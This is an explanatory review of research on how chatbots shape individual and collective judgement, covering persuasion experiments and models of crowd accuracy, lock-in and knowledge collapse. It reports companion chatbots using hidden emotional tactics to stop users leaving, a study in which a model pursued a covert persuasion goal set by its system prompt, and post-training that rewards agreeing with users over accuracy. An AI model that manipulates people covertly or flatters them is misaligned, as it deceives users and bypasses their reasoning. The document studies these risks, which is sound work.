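# The soft influence of chatbots on collective reasoning and judgement

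## What soft influence is and how a chatbot can exert it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. People ask chatbots for facts, help with a letter, or advice about a sore knee or a difficult manager. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to a Pew Research Center survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

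Soft influence is a change in people's beliefs, reasoning or choices caused by what a chatbot says and how it frames it, without coercion or payment. For example, someone might ask a chatbot which of two savings accounts suits them and open the one it recommends. Much soft influence is of this kind and is welcome. Collective judgement is an answer or decision, such as a verdict, an election result or a price, that results from combining many people's views through discussion, voting, averaging or a market. Soft influence on enough individuals could alter collective judgement, but most experiments concern one person in one short conversation, often on a topic that the researchers chose, so they don't establish how chatbots affect a population in ordinary use.

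Coercion is not soft influence because it takes options away, as when an employer threatens dismissal. Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs. A chatbot can influence people that way, but it can also influence them with an answer in which every sentence is true, if the selection favours one side. Mass-produced propaganda starts with a campaign, whose organisers use machines to write posts in bulk and show them to people who never asked for them. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, describe accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI tools to write polarising posts for both ends of the political spectrum. With a chatbot, the user usually starts the conversation, and there may be no campaign.

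### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication, by fair or unfair means. For example, a man who sees no need for a flu vaccine might ask a chatbot about it, read the figures for his age group and book an appointment. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses the word in this broad sense, though some writers use it only for honest argument.

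Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. For example, when a user says goodbye on a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, the chatbot may hint at something they will miss if they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sorts such replies into six tactics. Its results suggest that subtle tactics, such as playing on the fear of missing out, can prolong a conversation without the user noticing, while openly needy or controlling ones are more likely to cause a backlash. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that concealment is common in manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes this concealment as a gap between a stated aim, such as helping, and a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade.

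Steering is a consistent shift of a person's or group's choices in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. If a chatbot tends to name the same two brands first when people ask about laptops, more of them will probably buy those brands, even if the chatbot's developer never planned it. Leaving intention out of the definition is useful because researchers can count which laptops people buy, even though they disagree about whether a language model can intend anything.

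Jones and Bergen doubt that a bright line separates fair persuasion from manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as a borderline case. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by method. They argue that manipulation does harm even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass a person's reasoning.

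### How a chatbot comes to lean one way

A chatbot can favour one side without anyone intending it to. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words of text tends to repeat the claims that appear most often in that text, including common misconceptions. It also picks up the writers' rhetorical habits.

Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it answers. Typically, people or other models score its answers, and the training reinforces whatever scores well. If the raters give higher scores to answers that agree with them, the model becomes more likely to agree with users. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this kind of training can favour agreement with the user over factual accuracy.

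The company that offers a chatbot to the public usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot follows and the user usually does not see. In nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose system prompt set a covert goal. One version of the prompt also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, while another told it not to deceive or invent facts. A comparison group read information cards that favoured one side. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

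Many chatbots also search the web before answering, and a slant in the pages they retrieve can carry over into the answer. Finding more sources does not necessarily make an answer more reliable, because many pages may repeat a popular misconception. Zhang and colleagues looked for web support for the claims in 200 model answers and found that the amount of support distinguished sound answers from false ones no better than chance.

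Some of these causes are quicker to change than others. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and every user gets the new version, whereas a slant that comes from the training text is harder to add or remove.

### Why fluent text passes for knowledge

A chatbot's lean matters only if people take its answers seriously, and people have had good reason to trust well-written prose. Zhang and colleagues point out that before generative AI, such prose took education and editing to produce, so polish was an imperfect but usable sign of competence. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is hard to fake. Language models let people produce polished prose with almost no effort, but readers still treat polish as a sign of competence.

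The habit may also come partly from something more basic than experience with good writers. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in "processing fluency", and *Illusory implications* explains that people tend to judge what they process easily more favourably. Repetition and clear print both make a statement easier to process. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on white. People judged the legible black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, while their judgements of the yellow ones stayed at chance level. The experiment varied ink colour, not how well a paragraph was organised, so it supports the general mechanism more than any particular claim about chatbots. Hinds and colleagues make a closer connection to chatbots,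 saying that AI-generated text is often more grammatical, more densely informative and more logically ordered than human writing, and that people read those features as expertise.

A language model also produces these features easily. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Plausibility as Failure* that its basic training task, predicting likely text, rewards coherence and plausibility over truth. Their evaluators scored chatbot answers over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors pass. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result from 81 readers who had only the text to judge by. The readers rated fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

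Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which an "AI-generated" label lowered people's trust in true headlines. People can trust an answer too much because it reads smoothly or too little because it is labelled as AI-generated, and neither reaction depends on whether the content is right.

### How experiments measure influence

Someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot might have changed it anyway. Researchers therefore run randomised experiments, in which chance decides who talks to the chatbot or which version they get. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck comes from the chatbot.

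*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the adviser was randomly chosen to be either an AI assistant with a record of arguing for the right answer or one with a record of arguing for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The questions were deliberately hard. People in a trial run got only 47% of them right when choosing between two options, so participants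 had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the assistant's arguments. But people often consult chatbots when they know similarly little, and nobody tells them the correct answer afterwards.

Studies measure opinion on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary from person to person. If support for a carbon tax has a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation raises average support by 5 points, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When Zhang and colleagues added a display showing how much evidence supported each summary, readers rated the accurate summaries 4.15 points above the fabricated ones, an unusually large effect of 1.82 standard deviations. However, the researchers had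 made sure that the display was always correct, which no company could guarantee in a working product.

### Four routes from a chatbot to a group

A chatbot can influence people most directly by arguing a case, for example when a user asks why rent control fails, or whether it does. Conversation seems to make the argument more persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a discussion with the assistant swayed people substantially more than a bare statement that the correct answer was A. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

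A chatbot can also influence people without arguing, by framing a question or drafting a text. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five models, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit. They used one of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. Among replies generated without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 contained at least one technique, and 34.3% used framing, the choice of angle from which to present a matter. Popular human replies to the same posts contained some technique 63.4% of the time. The models' most common technique was "logical appeal", a label broad enough to cover 82% of replies to requests for a simple explanation, so their near-total figure is less alarming than it looks. Because the users were simulated, the study could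 not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

When a chatbot drafts text for someone, it can also influence readers who have never used the chatbot. If it words a letter to a councillor a little more firmly than the sender would have, the councillor may think the sender's opinion is stronger than it is. To study this, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had readers rate 10,008 paragraphs for the writer's apparent political opinion, confidence, personality and more, without telling them that AI might have been involved.

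Groups also use chatbots to prepare for discussions and during the discussions themselves. A committee member may ask a chatbot for talking points, or the committee may have it condense a long report and later summarise the meeting. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe AI used this way as a mediator of information, in addition to being a producer and receiver. Mediation can change how certain a claim sounds. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), hedged statements in scientific texts became more assertive as the texts passed from one AI system to another. Readers then rated the results as more credible than the originals, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for one set of texts and 0.90 for another. Their intentions to act on what they read did not seem to change correspondingly, so a committee working from such a summary might feel surer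 of the evidence but vote the same way.

The remaining route is for a chatbot to give many people much the same answer, which each of them carries separately into a vote, a purchase or a forecast, without any discussion or argument. Adding up votes or averaging guesses partly cancels people's unrelated mistakes, but not the mistakes they share, which are known as correlated errors.

### What "collective" adds

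A push that is trivial for one person can matter across a population. Suppose a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, with opinions spread along a bell curve. If everyone moved a tenth of a standard deviation towards yes, hardly anyone would notice the change in a friend, but 54% of people would be on the yes side. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about harm, which may be slight for each individual but large for a society. Hinds and colleagues suspect that the main risk comes from scale and coordination more than from the power of any single message.

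The 54% figure depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that all the influence is in the same direction. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that persuasive AI text for opposing sides will cancel out. This is plausible when rival campaigns use similar tools, but less so when millions of people consult a single model that leans one way. The second assumption is that the message reaches everyone. If it reaches one person in four, the yes side gets 51%. In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, but outside the laboratory most people may never raise the subject with a chatbot.

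## Models of how a shared adviser changes a group's judgement

If a chatbot shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, the group's judgement may get better or worse. Mathematical models show that the outcome depends on the mistakes people were already making and on how the group combines their answers. The simplest of these models needs only school algebra.

### Better individuals, worse crowd

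Several people estimate a number, and the group takes the average of their answers as its judgement. Call one person's estimate x, the group's average m and the true value T. The person's error, x − T, has two parts: the distance from the person to the average, x − m, and the distance from the average to the truth, m − T. Squaring their sum gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)².

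Now average each term over everyone in the group. The middle term vanishes, because people's distances from their own average add up to zero. The average of the first term is the variance, which measures how widely the estimates spread. The last term is the crowd's squared error and is the same for everyone. Therefore

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

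This identity is the social scientist Scott Page's "diversity prediction theorem". It holds for any set of numbers, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the estimates need not be independent.

Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They then ask the same chatbot, which answers 120, and each moves their estimate halfway towards that answer.

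| | Estimate before | Squared error | Estimate after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Person B | 90 | 100 | 105 | 25 |
| Person C | 110 | 100 | 115 | 225 |
| Person D | 140 | 1,600 | 130 | 900 |
| Average individual | | 550 | | 287.5 |
| Crowd (average estimate) | 105 | 25 | 112.5 | 156.25 |

The average individual squared error falls by almost half, while the crowd's squared error becomes more than six times as large. At first, A and B guessed too low and C and D too high, so their mistakes largely cancelled. After the advice, nobody guesses below 100, so no underestimates remain to cancel the overestimates. The variance of the guesses drops from 525 to 131.25. The chatbot's squared error was 400, smaller than the average person's before the advice, so it was not a bad adviser by individual standards.

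Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, write the same identity in terms of changes, so that the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. When people's estimates become more alike, individual error therefore always falls by more, or rises by less, than group error, and it can fall while group error rises. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier sets of experiments in which people saw or discussed one another's estimates, and found that variance fell in 90% of 2,236 trials. No chatbot took part, but the identity holds whatever makes estimates more alike. An experiment that measures only whether each user became more accurate can therefore miss a loss of group accuracy.

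More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd wiser, because spreading the estimates out usually increases the individual errors too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error becomes more than forty times larger. A crowd can also be accurate with no diversity, as when four people all give the correct answer of 100. According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error.

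### When the shared adviser helps

A chatbot improves the crowd's estimate if people already share a worse bias. If each of the four original estimates were 40 higher, they would be 120, 130, 150 and 180, with an average of 145 and a squared error of 2,025. If everyone then moved halfway to the chatbot's estimate of 120, the average would fall to 132.5 and the squared error to 1,056.25. The chatbot's error is the same as before, but it is now smaller than the crowd's and in the same direction.

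A chatbot that errs in the opposite direction from the group can also help, as long as it doesn't pull the group too far past the truth. For the original four people, whose estimates average 105, any answer between 85 and 105 would improve the group's estimate if everyone moved halfway towards it.

People are likely to share a bias when a misconception is widespread or the subject is technical, and these are also cases in which they might naturally ask a chatbot. However, a model trained on people's writing may have learned the same misconception. Its advice then removes the disagreement among them but leaves their shared bias unchanged.

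### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

The four-person example concerns a single question. Over many questions, the important factor is how strongly people's errors go together, measured by a correlation, r. If r is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, everyone errs together.

Suppose that n people's errors each have variance v and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of k unrelated errors has variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent judgements:

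k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 people and r = 0.1, k is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Enlarging the crowd further barely helps, because k can never exceed 1/r. A million people with the same correlation also count as about 10.

Even light reliance on a chatbot can produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors. Imagine 1,000 people whose errors are unrelated and not biased in either direction, and a chatbot whose errors are typically as large as one person's. If everyone gives the chatbot's answer a weight of one quarter and their own three quarters, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.1. Each person's expected squared error falls by 37.5%, but that of the crowd's average answer becomes about 63 times as large. The calculation is weakest in assuming that people's errors start out unrelated. People who went to similar schools and read the same newspapers already share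 errors, and a chatbot that merely replaces a shared source may leave the correlation about where it was.

AI systems share errors too, so consulting several of them may add less information than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number of fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

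### Condorcet's theorem, with one chatbot or several

Groups that choose between two options usually vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now the standard argument for trusting a majority. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters judge independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each voter is wrong more often than not, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

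Suppose those 101 voters all ask one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and all do what it recommends. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 80%, because everyone now votes the same way. If the voters were right only half the time on their own, following the chatbot would raise both individual and majority accuracy from 50% to 80%.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) extends the theorem to a user who consults a panel of equally accurate, independent AI advisers and sees how they vote. As the panel grows, its majority becomes more reliable, but the user also becomes more likely to see a split, meaning at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split in about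 61% of cases.

If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, starting at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60% of the time. A user who takes any split as a sign that the panel has failed will therefore often discard a good answer. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, however, because with 14 advisers at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6.

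Independence among advisers is the assumption most open to doubt here, as the nine AI judges show. Sasahara and colleagues found in simulations that correlated advisers split their votes less often, so a panel's agreement can look reassuring when its members are making the same mistakes. A user can't tell from a unanimous vote whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong. How people respond to several AI advisers has to be tested in experiments.

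### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

If the damage comes from people seeing the chatbot's answer before forming their own, a group can collect the two answers separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In the usual arrangement, one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides.

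Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement using more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from 10 datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

Most of the gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the person initially disagreed. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than the usual arrangement by about 12 points. People who saw bad advice usually stuck to their own correct answer, while tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. The gains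 outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but they might not with a less accurate AI.

The tree also takes more human effort, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. And it depends on the first person judging independently. A hospital can have a doctor read a scan before seeing the software's result, but it is much harder to get voters or committee members to make up their minds before they ask a chatbot.

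### Opinions that spread through a network

In the models so far, each person consults the chatbot once. In reality, people talk, change their minds and talk again, and chatbot developers may train new versions on what people have written in the meantime.

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described repeated influence with a rule: in every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose Ana thinks a repair will cost 90 and Ben thinks 120. Ana gives her own opinion a weight of 3/4 and Ben's 1/4, while Ben weighs the two equally. After one round Ana is at 97.5 and Ben at 105, after two they are at about 99.4 and 101.3, and eventually they agree on 100. This is lower than 105, the plain average of their starting opinions, because Ana gives Ben's opinion less weight than he gives hers, so her starting opinion counts for two-thirds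 of the consensus.

In a large group, the consensus comes close to the truth if everyone starts with some unbiased information and no one's opinion counts for much more than the rest. A chatbot that everyone consults can easily break the second condition. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a chatbot to DeGroot's network. The chatbot has no information of its own. It trains on a weighted average of people's opinions, passes the result back to them and then trains on the opinions it has influenced.

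In one model, a society is split into a majority and a minority, and people talk mostly within their own group. The majority's opinions already carry too much weight, and a chatbot that retrains quickly amplifies the imbalance. If the chatbot retrains slowly enough, some range of training weights for the two groups improves the consensus across all the levels of segregation and reliance on AI that the model covers. If it retrains faster than that, practically no choice of weights does so across all of them. When the two groups rely on the chatbot equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse. Using a separate system for each topic, trained on the people who know that topic first-hand, improves the consensus on every topic.

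The most doubtful assumption in DeGroot's model is that people receive evidence only at the start. Ana and Ben, for example, will eventually see the repair bill. The model also keeps the weights fixed, whereas people can stop trusting a source that keeps getting things wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues on consistently wrong assistants, participants largely stopped trusting the assistants once they learned the correct answers. The model is therefore a better guide to questions that later evidence won't settle, such as whether a past war was justified.

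*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models the spread of errors instead of opinions. In this model, people pick up errors from one another and from AI and correct some of them by checking, while the AI retrains partly on what people now believe. Errors die out if a single amplification factor is below one and keep growing if it is above one. But they can grow only if people's sharing would multiply errors faster than checking removes them even without AI. The result depends heavily on how much reposting and platform rankings magnify a mistake.

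### Knowledge collapse

A group can also lose knowledge without coming to believe anything false, if unusual ideas drop out of circulation. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to do full research, use AI or do nothing. Full research draws an idea from anywhere on the curve, while AI costs less but draws only from the middle. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent ideas. People earn more the closer they bring public knowledge to the full curve, and they learn from earlier rounds which method earns more.

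Every ten rounds in the model, a new generation arrives and assumes that the knowledge it finds is all there is. The AI then draws from the middle of a distribution that has already narrowed, so the losses accumulate. When AI was 20% cheaper than full research, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when the two cost the same.

In this model, rare ideas become more valuable as they become scarcer. If people notice this quickly enough, they return to full research and limit the damage. Without the turnover of generations, the tails thin out but public knowledge doesn't keep getting worse.

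The most doubtful assumption is how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, the AI never supplies an idea more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which excludes over 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect almost disappeared. He did find signs of a cut-off when he asked two small models, Phi-2 and Llama 2, to list 20 languages 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. But these models are old and weak by current standards, and a user who wants something unusual can ask for it.

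In another model, a similar result follows when people make less effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, review a theory by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which working on a problem produces both an answer and shared knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case, for example, finds an answer for the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. An AI system can supply the answer without adding to that knowledge. If doctors then make less effort, shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI's advice, which depends on it, gets worse.

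Collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do not estimate the size of that cut. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They add that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or used the time saved to work on harder problems, whose solutions could add to public knowledge.

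### Lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that exchanges between people and chatbots can make a false belief permanent. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity and keep making new, imperfect observations of it. They also consult an AI that learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects that person's own earlier opinion.

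People therefore count the same evidence again in every round. Their own observations add up one at a time, but the confidence that circulates through the AI can compound. Once it does, new observations hardly matter, and any early error the group made becomes permanent.

Whether confidence multiplies depends on the number of people and on two levels of trust. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however many observations it makes; otherwise it is certain to reach the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group misses the truth whenever both weights are above 0.1.

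That low threshold, which would be lower still for a million users, depends on the assumption that the AI's trust in each person doesn't shrink as the number of people grows. Qiu and colleagues say that this trust does tend to shrink, noting that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI simply averaged its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the expression would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, whatever the size of the group. They may do so when asking about an unfamiliar disease, but probably not when asking about their own street. The model also leaves out any knowledge the AI has of its own and any reason for people to check facts, both of which would work against lock-in.

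Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents converged on a view near one end of the scale. The agents followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people. In real ChatGPT conversations, the diversity of value-laden ideas fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

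*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a related model, of writing style rather than belief, that casts doubt on the idea that retraining makes people alike. In the model, writers drift towards a mixture of their own preferred style and a chatbot's. When all writers conform to the same degree, retraining the chatbot on their work changes the style they converge towards, but not how much they differ from one another. That depends on how much weight they keep on their own preferences, and personalised chatbots can preserve more of their differences. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation for beliefs, because they think it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

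### When someone steers on purpose

Unlike the previous models, in which nobody intends to mislead the group, *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines how a ruling elite would shape public opinion if AI made persuasion cheap. In each period, the elite, which may be public-spirited or selfish, must choose between two policies and needs majority support for its choice. It can shift opinion at a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the shift. It also knows that changing circumstances may later make it prefer the other policy.

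This uncertainty gives the elite a reason to keep the public divided. Suppose 80% of people support a policy that the elite no longer wants. The elite has to shift 30% of the public to get its way. If support had been 51%, it would have had to shift only 1%. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, the larger shift costs 900 times as much. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. The elite moves opinion faster when persuasion is cheaper.

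When two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, an evenly divided public is also easy for the other side to win over. The elite in power may therefore prefer a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that its rival won't find it worthwhile to overturn. Suppose that getting the preferred policy is worth 1 and that shifting a share x of the public costs 10x². The rival will then find it worthwhile to shift up to about 32% of the public, so a majority of 82% is safe. If the cost falls to 4x², the rival will find it worthwhile to shift up to half the public, so only unanimity is safe. If the cost falls further, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over a long period, very low persuasion costs therefore pushed opinion towards a 50–50 split even with two elites.

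"Polarisation" here means only that people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, regardless of how extreme their views are or whether they dislike one another. The model isn't specific to chatbots, since the elite could just as well use schools or television.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the elite can move opinion to any level it chooses, at a known cost, while the opposition does nothing until its own turn in power. Real opponents campaign at the same time, often with the same tools. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. If the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off within weeks, an elite that paid to create a useful division this year would have to pay again before it could benefit from it.

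## Experiments in which a chatbot is told to persuade

To model a group, researchers have to assume how strongly a chatbot influences each member. Experiments can measure this influence, and most of them study overt persuasion, in which a chatbot openly argues for a position on an assigned topic.

### The standard experiment

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to discuss the statement with a chatbot instructed to change their minds or to join a control group, which has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the chatbot group now averages 60 and the control group 51, the conversation had an effect of 9 points.

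The control group matters most when researchers pick people with strong opinions. Someone who gave an unusually high rating in a careless moment will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody has argued with them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory, so in one of its experiments the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about firefighters, medical care or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

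An effect of 9 points is a shift along the scale and doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. People who move from 20 to 29 still disagree, while people who move from 45 to 54 now agree. Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who agree, in percentage points.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out which changes most affected persuasion.

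| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o's post-training of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies: open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies: leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
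| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Post-training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more so.

The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.50-point difference in their persuasiveness comes from whatever OpenAI changed in post-training. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in training computation would produce a smaller gain. A company can therefore make its chatbot more persuasive with an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to.

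Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, an open model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money or computing power could do the same, and the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop it.

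Personalisation added little, despite fears about individually targeted messages after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but the larger experiments did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. An advantage of that size is easy to miss in a smaller sample.

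### Chatbots against human persuaders and advertisements

An effect of 9 or 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared people and AI models arguing for the same UK policies in text chats. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Most of these debaters later returned for another round after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

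| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

None of the debaters or online workers had an estimated effect above the AI's average. However, the contest was in writing and between strangers, so they couldn't use tone of voice, as a canvasser on a doorstep can, or draw on years of trust, as a friend can.

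*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Its two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower in-state college fees. Conversations with chatbots raised support for this by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign would find it much easier to get people to watch the video than to have the conversation.

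Chen and colleagues also ranked the models. On raising the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of participants on its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Google's Gemini 3 by 13.6 and xAI's Grok 4 by 10.7. The order was much the same on immigration. These models date from 2025, and an update can quickly change such a ranking, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

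### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points. Listening at length before arguing and appealing to the user's moral values, both well regarded by campaigners, were less effective than the simplest instruction.

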